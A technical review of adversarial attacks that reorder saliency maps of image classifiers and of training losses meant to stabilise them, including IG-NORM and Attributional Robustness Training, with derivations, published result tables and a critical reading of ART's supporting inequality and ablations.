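# Gradient alignment and rank-correlation losses for stable saliency maps

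## Saliency maps, the attacks that reorder them, and training against those attacks

A saliency map, or attribution, gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for how much it mattered to a particular output. In an image classifier the features are pixels, and people usually view the scores as a heat map over the image. A neural network outputs a class and a probability but no reasons, but a pathologist whose software has labelled a slide malignant can at least check where the high scores fall before deciding where to take a biopsy.

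An attacker can change an image imperceptibly, without changing the predicted class, and still move the high saliency scores to another part of the image. Since 2019, researchers have proposed adding terms to the training loss to counter this. Some terms align the model's gradient with the image, some keep the gradients at neighbouring inputs parallel, and some act on the ranking of the features. The standard comparison for all of them is min-max training, which is slow because it searches for the worst perturbation of each training example before every update. The newer losses are useful if they give equally stable rankings with less computation and little loss of accuracy, and if the more stable maps still describe the model.

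### The input gradient and integrated gradients

Write $f_y(x)$ for the score that a classifier assigns to class $y$ when the input is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. This is usually the logit, the number that the network computes just before it converts its scores into probabilities. The simplest saliency map is the input gradient,

$$g(x) = \nabla_x f_y(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f_y}{\partial x_d}\right).$$

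Each entry in the map is the rate at which the class score changes as one input feature increases slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole map. Many researchers then take absolute values, so that a pixel counts as important whether increasing it raises or lowers the score.

The input gradient has a known weakness, saturation. Take a model with one feature and the score $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$. At $x = 2$ the score has levelled off and the gradient is 0, although the feature is the only reason the score is 1 and not 0. Integrated gradients (IG) deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $a$, often a black image, and multiplying by the distance travelled:

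$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - a_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_y(a + t(x-a))}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the example, with $a = 0$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so IG is 2 × ½ = 1. This is the right answer because IG scores always add up to $f_y(x) - f_y(a)$, a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with an average over $m$ points, so one IG map requires $m$ gradient computations.

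Both maps are computed from derivatives with respect to the input, and methods for stabilizing them do not always work on other kinds of map. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that most such methods failed to stabilize, or even worsened, maps built from an image transformer's attention weights.

### The attribution attack

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, wrote the attack as a constrained optimisation. For a saliency map $I$ and a function $D$ that measures how far two maps differ, the attacker solves

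$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) = \arg\max_c f_c(x).$$

The first constraint limits the change in each pixel to at most $\epsilon$, and the second keeps the predicted class the same. The attacker knows the model's weights. Starting from the original image, the attack repeatedly computes the gradient of $D$ with respect to the pixels, changes every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that increases $D$, and clips the result to stay within the $\epsilon$ limit. It then returns the image with the largest $D$ among those that kept their label. Depending on the choice of $D$, the attack lowers the scores of the $k$ features that ranked highest at the start, shifts the map's centre of mass, or concentrates the scores in a region the attacker has picked.

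In tests on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, randomly shifting every pixel up or down by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, left on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels in the top 1,000. The iterative attacks disrupted the maps far more. IG was the hardest of the tested maps to disturb, but it was still far from robust. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also choose the resulting map, for example giving a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, while keeping the label the same and all the class scores nearly constant.

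These attacks are possible because a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the input gradient, to first order, by $g(x+\delta) - g(x) \approx H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the input. A linear model has $H = 0$, so no attack can change its map. In a curved model with many inputs, small changes to thousands of pixels add up, and Ghorbani and colleagues showed for a simple one-layer case that the relative change in the map grows with the dimension. They also showed that in deeper networks the direction that most disturbs the map can be at right angles to the direction that most disturbs the prediction, which is a reason not to expect that protecting one will fully protect the other.

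The same paper points out that the gradient map correctly reports the network's local sensitivity both before and after the perturbation. The maps differ because that sensitivity changes abruptly between the two inputs. One can blur the map afterward, but fixing the underlying problem requires changing the model, and hence its training.

### Three measures of agreement between maps

Suppose a model has four features, and an attack changes the map from $u = (10, 9, 2, 1)$ to $v = (9, 10, 1, 2)$.

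Kendall's rank correlation is the share of feature pairs that both maps order alike minus the share that they order oppositely:

$$\tau(u,v) = \frac{2}{d(d-1)} \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sign}(u_i-u_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(v_i-v_j).$$

Four features make six pairs. Two pairs, features 1 and 2 and features 3 and 4, have swapped order, and the other four pairs keep theirs. So $\tau = (4-2)/6 \approx 0.33$, on a scale from −1 to 1.

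Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that the two maps have in common. For $k = 2$, both maps pick features 1 and 2, so the overlap is 100%. For $k = 1$, the maps pick different features, so the overlap is 0%.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two maps, treated as vectors, $u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$. Here it is 184/186, or about 0.99.

The same attack can count as a serious reordering, a complete failure or almost no change, depending on the measure. Kendall's correlation treats a swap between 10 and 9 the same as a swap between 10 and 1. It also gives most of its weight to features that people rarely look at. In a 784-pixel image, about three quarters of all pairs lie wholly outside the top 100. Doubling every score in $v$ changes none of the three measures, but it raises the Euclidean distance between the maps from 2 to almost 14. The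 three measures also don't account for where pixels are, so a high score that moves to an adjacent pixel counts as lost. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* proposes adding locality to the metrics for this reason.

Kendall's correlation and top-k overlap change only in jumps, when two scores swap order. Their derivative is therefore zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent cannot optimise them directly. Every loss designed to stabilise rankings uses a smooth substitute instead.

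### Min-max training and the IG-NORM objectives

Adversarial training (AT), in the form that Madry and colleagues made standard, protects predictions. With $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\ell$ for its classification loss, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x', y; \theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbed input $x'$ on which the model does worst, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), the same step-and-clip routine as the attribution attack. The outer minimisation then updates the weights on that input. To protect saliency maps, the inner step maximises the distance between the maps of the original and perturbed inputs. *FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the general loss, $\ell(x,y) + \lambda \max_{x'} d\big(S(x'), S(x)\big)$, for any smooth map $S$ and distance $d$, and recovers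 several existing methods from it, including the two usually used for comparison.

Those two come from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*. They apply integrated gradients in an unusual way, to the loss and not to a class score, and along the path from the clean input $x$ to the perturbed input $x'$ and not from a baseline. By completeness the entries of $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')$ add up to $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$, so they divide the change in loss among the pixels. IG-NORM penalises the sum of their absolute values:

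$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{x'} \big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\big\|_1\Big].$$

The absolute values do the work. Imagine a perturbation that raises the loss by 5 through some pixels and lowers it by 5 through others. The loss has not moved, and adversarial training has nothing to correct, but the 1-norm is 10. Chen and colleagues prove that with a plain sum in place of the norm, and $\lambda = 1$, the objective collapses into adversarial training exactly. Their second objective, IG-SUM-NORM, uses the sum and the norm together, which amounts to adversarial training with an attribution penalty, weighted by $\beta$:

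$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \big\{\ell(x',y;\theta) + \beta \big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\big\|_1\big\}\Big].$$

Each update has an attack step, which searches for $x'$, and a gradient step, which holds $x'$ fixed and changes the weights. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the attack step took 40 moves and used a 10-point approximation of IG at each, so every update required about 400 input gradients per training example.

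Chen and colleagues then ran Ghorbani and colleagues' attack against IG maps on four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Flower (17 kinds of flower). They measured overlap in the top 100 pixels, or the top 1,000 on Flower.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Top-k overlap | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.17% | 46.61% | 0.1758 |
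| | AT | 98.40% | 62.56% | 0.2422 |
| | IG-NORM | 98.74% | 71.36% | 0.2841 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 98.34% | 72.45% | 0.3111 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 90.86% | 39.01% | 0.4610 |
| | AT | 85.73% | 46.12% | 0.6251 |
| | IG-NORM | 85.13% | 59.22% | 0.6171 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 85.44% | 72.08% | 0.6747 |
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 98.57% | 54.16% | 0.6790 |
| | AT | 97.59% | 68.85% | 0.7520 |
| | IG-NORM | 97.02% | 74.81% | 0.7555 |
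| | IG-SUM-NORM | 95.68% | 74.04% | 0.7684 |
| Flower | Ordinary | 86.76% | 8.12% | 0.4978 |
| | AT | 83.82% | 55.87% | 0.7784 |
| | IG-NORM | 85.29% | 64.68% | 0.7591 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.35% | 66.33% | 0.7974 |

IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM both beat adversarial training on top-k overlap on all four datasets. IG-SUM-NORM also beats it on Kendall's correlation on all four, but IG-NORM falls slightly below it on Fashion-MNIST and Flower, so the improvement is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Much of the gain over ordinary training comes from adversarial training without any attribution term, which raises the overlap on Flower from 8% to 56%. Clean accuracy drops by more than five points on Fashion-MNIST, about the same as for adversarial training, although the paper describes the loss as small. On Flower, IG-SUM-NORM loses 4.4 points, which is six images because the test set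 has only 136.

The optimisation also fell well short of its goal. On MNIST, the IG-NORM penalty was still 10 to 20 when training ended, while the classification loss was about 1. Chen and colleagues suspected that the cause was the second derivatives their objectives require, and found that training became less stable as networks grew deeper.

### Second derivatives, ReLU and softplus

Gradient descent on a loss that contains an input gradient requires differentiating that gradient. The software runs backpropagation once to compute $\nabla_x f$, then again through that computation. This technique, called double backpropagation, dates from 1992. An attack on the map also needs second derivatives, in this case with respect to the input. These are the entries of the Hessian.

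Most of the image classifiers in this literature use the ReLU activation, $\max(0, z)$, whose slope is 0 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. In a network with a single hidden unit, $f(x) = u\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, the input gradient is $uw$ while the unit is on. The derivative of $uw$ is 0 with respect to the input $x$ and $u$ with respect to the weight $w$. Training can therefore still update the weight, but the search for a perturbed input has no direction to follow. Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* that the same problem occurs in larger networks, because the logits of any piecewise-linear network have a zero Hessian with respect to the input.

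The saliency maps of ReLU networks are still unstable because they change in jumps, whenever a perturbation switches a unit on or off. The derivative on either side of a jump does not show where the jump is. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) shows that losses on input gradients also have these jumps, in both the inputs and the weights, although averaging over batches makes them less troublesome in practice.

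The usual repair is to replace ReLU with a smooth approximation, softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, and its second derivative is positive everywhere, with a peak of $\beta/4$ at $z = 0$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight in IG-SUM-NORM.) As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU, and its curvature concentrates in a narrow spike around the kink. At $\beta = 10$, the second derivative is 2.5 at the centre and about 0.07 at $z = 0.5$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore gives the optimiser a more usable signal, but from a function that differs more from the real network. Ivankay and colleagues found that the choice of $\beta$ significantly changes how robust a map appears to be.

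Researchers use softplus in different ways. Ghorbani and colleagues use it only to find the perturbed image, which they then test on the original ReLU network. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) uses softplus for the attribution term of its loss and ReLU for the classification term. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues make softplus a defence in its own right by training and deploying the network with it. They prove that the map cannot change by more than the largest Hessian norm times the length of the path from $x$ to $x'$, and that their upper bound on that norm decreases as $\beta$ decreases.

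### Two choices that separate the methods

The losses that followed IG-NORM differ in what they compare. Singh and colleagues' Attributional Robustness Training (ART) compares the input gradient with the image. Joo and colleagues compare the input gradients at two nearby points, while the integrated gradient regularizer (IGR), from Wang and Kong's *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022), compares two IG maps. R2ET, from Chen, Guo and colleagues' *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), works on ranks by widening the gap in score between the top-k features and the rest. Chen, Guo and colleagues object to using distances between maps because a perturbed map can be close to the original and still have different top features.

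The other choice is how to find the perturbed input, which largely determines how much compute training takes. IG-NORM runs an attack on the map itself, and ART runs one on its own alignment loss. IGR avoids a second search by reusing the perturbed input that adversarial training has already computed, but that input was chosen to damage the prediction rather than the map. Joo and colleagues, who call the inner maximisation the main obstacle to working on large datasets, draw a nearby point at random. R2ET uses no perturbed input and penalises the Hessian at the clean one. Its authors estimate that adversarial training multiplies the compute by the number of attack iterations. The last two methods need the least compute, but they assume that a model that is smooth at its training points, or on average around them, is also smooth in the one direction an attacker would look for, which only experiments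 can check.

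## Training the input gradient to match the image

In an ordinary network, the input gradient for a photograph of a dog looks like noise. Adversarial training has the side effect of making the dog's outline appear in this gradient, which serves as a saliency map. Attributional Robustness Training (ART) directly trains the map to resemble the image, in the hope that this will keep the map stable under attack. Earlier theory connects the resemblance with the robustness of the prediction, and the ART paper adds an inequality about the map itself.

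### Alignment and the distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from a linear classifier for two classes. It computes the score $\Psi(x) = z \cdot x$ and picks the class by the sign of the score, so its input gradient is $z$ everywhere. The decision boundary is the set of points where $z \cdot x = 0$. The shortest way there from $x$ runs parallel to $z$, and its length is

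$$\rho(x) = \frac{|x \cdot z|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos(x, z)|.$$

Etmann and colleagues define the alignment of an image and its saliency map by the same formula, with the gradient in place of $z$:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla\Psi(x)|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|}.$$

For this classifier, alignment equals the distance to the boundary. For example, the image $x = (3, 4)$ has length 5. If $z$ is also $(3, 4)$, the map is parallel to the image, and alignment and distance are both 5, the largest possible value for this $x$. If $z = (1, 0)$, both are 3.

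The alignment no longer equals the distance to the decision boundary when the score includes a constant. For the score $z \cdot x + b$, the distance is $|z \cdot x + b|/\|z\|$, but the alignment is still $|z \cdot x|/\|z\|$. If $z = (1, 0)$, $b = -2.9$ and the first coordinate of $x$ is 3, the boundary is 0.1 away and the alignment is 3.

Deep networks have such constants, their bias terms. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every logit, and a theorem of Euler's then gives $f_i(x) = x \cdot \nabla f_i(x)$, just as in the linear case. With biases $b_k$, Etmann and colleagues prove that

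$$f_i(x) = x \cdot \nabla_x f_i(x) + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial b_k}(x).$$

A network with many classes brings another complication. Its distance to the boundary depends on $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the difference between the predicted class's logit and the nearest rival's, but the saliency map shows only $g$, the gradient of the predicted class's logit. Writing $\beta^\dagger$ for the difference between the two classes' bias sums, and $\tilde\rho$ for the distance one gets by treating the network as linear around $x$, they obtain

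$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha(x) + \|x\| \left\| \frac{g^\dagger}{\|g^\dagger\|} - \frac{g}{\|g\|} \right\| + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}.$$

Alignment tracks robustness when both correction terms are small, that is, when $g$ and $g^\dagger$ point the same way and the biases contribute little. If these terms are small, a model whose boundary is far away must have high alignment. But a model with high alignment can still have a nearby boundary, as the example with $b = -2.9$ shows. The theorem concerns the distance to a change of prediction and does not address the stability of the saliency map.

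To test the connection, Etmann and colleagues penalised the size of the loss gradient at different strengths to get 16 MNIST networks and seven ImageNet networks of varying robustness. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. Across individual images, alignment and distance correlated strongly on MNIST but not visibly on ImageNet. The ImageNet medians can rise without such a correlation because the dot products of image and normalised gradient scatter around zero, so the median of their absolute values measures how widely they scatter.

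The correction terms explain much of this. On ImageNet, stronger regularisation raised the linear part's share of the bound from below 0.55 to almost 0.85. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty made the networks closer to linear. On MNIST, the linear part dominated until the median distance reached about 2.4, then shrank abruptly at about the point where alignment stopped rising.

A later paper, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), compared input gradients with an independent estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more probable under the data distribution. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the similarity between the two rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell, for all three robustness objectives tested. On a small-image version of ImageNet, excessively robust models had both lower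 accuracy and lower similarity. This similarity measure is not Etmann and colleagues' $\alpha$, but the result is evidence against using a gradient's resemblance to the image as a simple measure of robustness.

Etmann and colleagues suggested training for alignment directly with the penalty $\|x\|^2\|\nabla f_i\|^2 - (x \cdot \nabla f_i)^2$, which is zero only when the image and gradient are parallel. They warned that the first term also shrinks the gradient, so any gain in robustness might come from the shrinking rather than from alignment. ART avoids this problem by using a cosine, which does not depend on the gradient's length.

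### The inequality behind ART

Singh and colleagues want to limit how far the map itself can move. Let $g(x)$ be the input gradient of the true class's logit. Subtracting each image from its own gradient, and correcting for it, gives

$$g(x+\delta) - g(x) = \big[g(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\big] - \big[g(x) - x\big] + \delta.$$

By the triangle inequality, the left side is no longer than the three pieces on the right laid end to end. Each bracket is the difference between a gradient and the image at which the network computes it. Both images lie within the allowed neighbourhood of $x$, so neither bracket can be longer than the largest such difference in that neighbourhood. Hence

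$$\max_{\delta} \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\| \;\le\; 2\max_{\delta}\|g(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\| + \max_\delta\|\delta\|.$$

If every gradient stays close to its own image, and the images are close to each other, the gradients must be close to each other too.

The derivation works for any target that changes slowly with the input, even one that isn't a picture and is unrelated to what the network computes. Replacing $x$ with a checkerboard that is the same for every input would give a slightly tighter bound, because the last term would vanish. So the inequality gives a reason to expect stable maps from this kind of training, but no reason to expect informative ones.

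### How much the inequality guarantees

With raw lengths, the inequality is nearly useless because a gradient is measured in logits per unit of brightness and an image in brightness, so their lengths need not be comparable. If the image has length 28 and the gradients have length 1, each gradient is at least 27 away from its image. The inequality then allows the map to change by 54, even though two vectors of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart.

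Rescaling the gradients and the image to length 1 makes the test fairer. The squared distance between unit vectors is $2(1 - \cos)$, as Singh, Sinha and colleagues (2019) note in the appendix to *On the Benefits of Attributional Robustness*, the preprint of the ART paper. If the gradient has cosine at least $c$ with the image everywhere in the neighbourhood, its distance from the image is at most $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. Two gradients are then at most $2\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ apart, ignoring the small term for $\delta$, so their cosine is at least $4c - 3$. Adding angles instead of distances gives a somewhat better bound of $2c^2 - 1$ for positive $c$, which is the best possible from this information alone.

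| Cosine of gradient with image | Guaranteed cosine between gradients, from distances | The same, from angles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 (no guarantee) | −0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

When the cosine between gradient and image is 0.5 or below, the triangle inequality allows the two gradients to point in opposite directions. Even at 0.9, which would be a very close match for a photograph, it guarantees only a cosine of about 0.6 between the two gradients. The omitted term weakens this guarantee slightly, since the usual perturbation of 8/255 per pixel is about 6% of the length of an image whose pixels are all near 0.5.

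Singh and colleagues report the cosines for the CIFAR-10 test set only as a box plot, without numerical values. ART models have the highest cosines, followed by adversarially trained models, with ordinarily trained models far lower. The cosines are also measured at clean images, while the inequality needs the lowest cosine in the whole neighbourhood. Their published results therefore don't establish that the inequality guarantees anything for a trained ART model.

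Singh and colleagues added this inequality later, to explain a method they already had. The first version of their preprint has the same loss and the same headline CIFAR-10 scores, but not the inequality. In that version, they motivated the loss by observing that meaningful saliency maps look like the image, and cited Etmann and colleagues' theorem.

### The triplet loss

ART does not simply maximise the cosine. It uses a triplet loss, a device from face recognition, where a network learns to place a photograph (the anchor) closer to another photograph of the same person (the positive) than to one of somebody else (the negative). In ART the anchor is the image, the positive is the input gradient of the true class $y$, and the negative is the input gradient of the runner-up, the wrong class $j$ with the highest logit. With $g^i$ for the gradient of class $i$ and $d(g^i, x) = 1 - \cos(g^i,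 x)$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{attr}}(x, y) = \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-[\,d(g^{j}, x) - d(g^{y}, x)\,]\big)\Big) = \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(\cos(g^{j}, x) - \cos(g^{y}, x)\big)\Big).$$

When both gradients match the image equally well, the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as the true class's gradient turns towards the image or the runner-up's turns away. Each cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the loss can't go below about 0.13. The loss never becomes completely flat, so minimizing it always favours separating the two gradients further.

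Singh and colleagues include the negative on the grounds that different classes should have different maps and the true class's map should look most like the image. They chose the runner-up because the model is most likely to confuse that class with the true one.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two cosines, so it is only loosely connected to the inequality. A model with cosines of 0.8 for the true class and 0.2 for the runner-up has a loss of about 0.44, as does a model with cosines of 0.1 and −0.5. The inequality guarantees a little stability for the first model and none for the second. Training can therefore lower the triplet loss without tightening the bound it is supposed to minimise. The loss is closer in form to Etmann and colleagues' theorem, where the boundary depends on the difference between two classes' gradients.

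### The training algorithm

The full objective adds the triplet loss, with a weight $\lambda$, to the classification loss $\ell$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(x+\delta, y) + \lambda L_{\text{attr}}(x+\delta, y)\big], \qquad \delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_{\text{attr}}(x+\delta, y).$$

For each batch of images, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Add uniform random noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to every pixel, with $\epsilon = 8/255$.
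2. Compute the derivative of $L_{\text{attr}}$ with respect to the pixels, move every pixel by 1.5/255 in the direction that increases the loss, and clip the result to the $\epsilon$ limit. Do this three times.
3. Find the runner-up class from the logits.
4. At the perturbed image, compute the input gradients of the true class and the runner-up, with softplus at $\beta = 50$ in place of ReLU.
5. Compute the classification loss at the same perturbed image, with ReLU, and add $\lambda = 0.5$ times the triplet loss.
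6. Update the weights.

Like adversarial training, ART is a min-max method, but it searches for the input whose gradients match the image worst. Ivankay and colleagues derive ART's regulariser from their general min-max objective.

The ART search takes three steps, whereas Singh and colleagues gave adversarial training ten on CIFAR-10 and seven on the other datasets. Each ART step has to differentiate through two input gradients, so a fair comparison of compute requires measured training times rather than step counts. Three steps of 1.5/255 can't move a pixel across the full 8/255 range, so the search relies on the random start to cover the neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, stability and accuracy levelled off or fell when the search ran longer than three steps. Raising $\lambda$ to about 0.75 improved stability but somewhat lowered clean accuracy, and raising it further did not improve stability.

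### Stability under attack

For the main test, Singh and colleagues ran Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack against IG maps, with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and 50 steps (100 on Flower). They used wide residual networks throughout and measured the overlap between the top 100 pixels (1,000 on Flower). SVHN is a dataset of house numbers cropped from street photographs.

| Dataset | Training | Top-k overlap | Kendall's correlation |
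|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 40.25% | 0.4917 |
| | AT | 69.00% | 0.7227 |
| | ART | 92.90% | 0.9176 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 60.43% | 0.5650 |
| | AT | 39.67% | 0.5556 |
| | ART | 61.37% | 0.7260 |
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 68.74% | 0.7648 |
| | AT | 86.13% | 0.8842 |
| | ART | 91.96% | 0.8934 |
| Flower | Ordinary | 38.22% | 0.5643 |
| | AT | 80.84% | 0.8414 |
| | ART | 79.84% | 0.8487 |

ART's advantage is clearest on CIFAR-10, where an attack that displaces 31 of the top 100 pixels in an adversarially trained network displaces seven in the ART network. The ART network also keeps slightly more clean accuracy. On GTSRB, ART leads by six points of overlap but by less than 0.01 in Kendall's correlation. On SVHN, its overlap is only one point higher than ordinary training's. It has a large lead over adversarial training there because adversarial training made the overlap much worse, which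 Singh and colleagues don't explain. On Flower, ART and adversarial training are level.

ART looks worse on Flower when the attack targets plain gradient maps, which are the maps its loss acts on. Adversarial training then keeps 72% of the top pixels and ART keeps 55%, according to figures in the preprint by Singh and colleagues that are not in the main table of the published paper. On CIFAR-10, ART keeps 76% and adversarial training keeps 55%. For GradSHAP, a relative of IG that averages gradients over several baselines, ART's lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks to three points, 48% to 45%.

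The published table also lists scores for IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM, which are well below ART's. Singh and colleagues copied these scores from Chen and colleagues, who had used a different network. On Flower, ordinary training gives an overlap of 38% in Singh and colleagues' wide residual network, compared with 8% in Chen and colleagues' network. Even adversarial training in the wide residual network beats the copied IG-NORM scores, although it lost to IG-NORM when Chen and colleagues trained both on the same architecture. So an unknown part of ART's lead over IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM comes from the network.

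Further tests on CIFAR-10 support the main result. When the attacker tried to give 1,000 images the saliency maps of other, randomly chosen images, ART maps kept an overlap of 71% and a Kendall's correlation of 0.65 with their originals, compared with 32% and 0.36 for adversarial training. ART also scored higher when Singh and colleagues varied the attack's limit from 2/255 to 12/255.

Singh and colleagues also tried to combine ART with adversarial training by having the search maximise the sum of the triplet loss and the classification loss. Accuracy under attack rose from 38% to 52%, but the top-k overlap fell from 93% to 74%, about five points above plain adversarial training. ART lost most of its advantage in overlap when the search no longer targeted only inputs with badly aligned gradients.

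### What the ablation implies about the inequality

If ART works because it minimises the right side of the inequality, other ways of minimising either side should work too. The appendix to the preprint by Singh and colleagues reports CIFAR-10 results for alternatives to the triplet loss. Attacked accuracy here means accuracy on inputs perturbed to cause misclassification.

| Attribution loss | Top-k overlap | Kendall's correlation | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
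|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in gradient, $\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|$ | 74.78% | 0.7140 | 91.34% | 15.15% |
| Euclidean distance from gradient to image | 68.41% | 0.6975 | 91.66% | 16.64% |
| Cosine distance from gradient to image | 91.25% | 0.8928 | 89.21% | 35.95% |
| Triplet loss, least likely class as negative | 90.75% | 0.8332 | 89.94% | 37.93% |
| Triplet loss, runner-up as negative (ART) | 92.90% | 0.9176 | 89.84% | 37.50% |

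Penalising the Euclidean distance to the image, which is the right side of the inequality, gave the least stable maps of the five, about as stable as those from adversarial training. Penalising the change in the gradient minimises the left side directly, but it gave only slightly more stable maps. Nearly all of the gain came from switching to cosine distance. The triplet construction added less than two points of overlap and 0.025 in Kendall's correlation, and with the wrong negative it lowered the correlation.

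So the inequality is a poor explanation of why ART works. The two Euclidean losses may have failed because they were poorly weighted. Singh and colleagues state that they used $\lambda = 0.5$ for all experiments, but a Euclidean distance to an image can be many times larger than a cosine distance, which never exceeds 2, so a weight that suits one may not suit the other. Even then, a bound that predicts results only after careful tuning explains little of why the method works.

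The gradient's length is a more likely explanation. A network can reduce the Euclidean change in its gradient by making the gradient shorter everywhere, without making its direction any steadier. That doesn't improve top-k overlap or Kendall's correlation, which don't depend on length. Using the Euclidean distance to the image as a loss has a related fault, because it partly trains the gradient to match the image's length, which affects neither measure.

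The last column of the table suggests something else that the inequality leaves out. Accuracy under attack more than doubles at the same point where the maps become stable. Etmann and colleagues' identity offers a reason. In a ReLU network without biases, $x \cdot g^y(x) = f_y(x)$, and so

$$\cos(g^y, x) = \frac{f_y(x)}{\|g^y(x)\|\,\|x\|}.$$

In such a network, a high cosine with the image means that the logit is large relative to its slope, so a small perturbation can change the logit by only a small fraction. Training for alignment would then be an indirect way of training for robust predictions, which by itself makes maps more stable, as Chen and colleagues showed for adversarial training. This can only be part of the explanation, because real networks have biases, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has far less stable maps than ART even though it classifies more attacked images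 correctly (44% to 38%).

The ablation compares Euclidean with cosine distance when the target is the image, but tries only Euclidean distance when the target is the gradient at a neighbouring input. It therefore can't show whether the image contributes anything beyond the choice of cosine distance. Testing a loss on the cosine between $g(x+\delta)$ and $g(x)$, with the same search and the same network, would settle this. Joo and colleagues' loss and IGR both use a cosine of this kind.

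### Black pixels and arbitrary scales

Ivankay and colleagues also object to using the image as a target, because a black pixel has the value zero and so adds nothing to the dot product of image and gradient, whatever its gradient is. They conclude that ART gives the network no objective for black pixels, although these make up most of an MNIST image and can matter a great deal. For example, the gap at the top of an open 4 distinguishes it from a 9.

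A cosine does constrain the gradient at black pixels, because its denominator includes the gradient at every pixel, as Etmann and colleagues had already noticed about their own measure. Take a four-pixel image $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and the gradient $(1, 1, 0.5, -0.5)$. Their cosine is 0.89, and it would rise to 1 if the gradient at the two black pixels went to zero. The cosine therefore favors black pixels having no influence, which is the wrong objective for the gap in the 4. It also doesn't depend on how the black pixels rank among themselves. The gradient $(1, 1, -0.5, 0.5)$ has the same cosine of 0.89, so an attack could swap the last two scores without changing it, although Kendall's correlation would count the swap.

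Ivankay and colleagues also object that alignment requires large gradients at bright pixels, where the network's response is most likely to be saturated and the gradient small.

When they trained ART themselves, it did no better than adversarial training on MNIST in top-k overlap and much worse on Fashion-MNIST. It beat adversarial training on a subset of ImageNet, where large black areas are rare. These results fit the objection, but a further experiment fits it less well. They rescaled the pixels from 0 to 1 to −1 to 1, so that black became −1 and counted in the dot product. If zeros were the main problem, the maps should have become much more stable. But on MNIST the overlap rose only from 0.52 to 0.58, and on Fashion-MNIST Kendall's correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.45.

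They attribute this to the arbitrary scale of the pixel values. Alignment pushes the gradient at black pixels to be negative when black is −1, but would push it to be positive if black were 0.2. The nearly uniform grey image $(0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5)$ has a cosine of 0.99 with the gradient $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, which gives every pixel the same score. If we subtract 0.5 from every pixel, a routine preprocessing step, and adjust the network's first layer to compensate, the predictions and gradient stay the same but the cosine drops to 0. Whether a map counts as aligned can therefore depend on how the image is stored.

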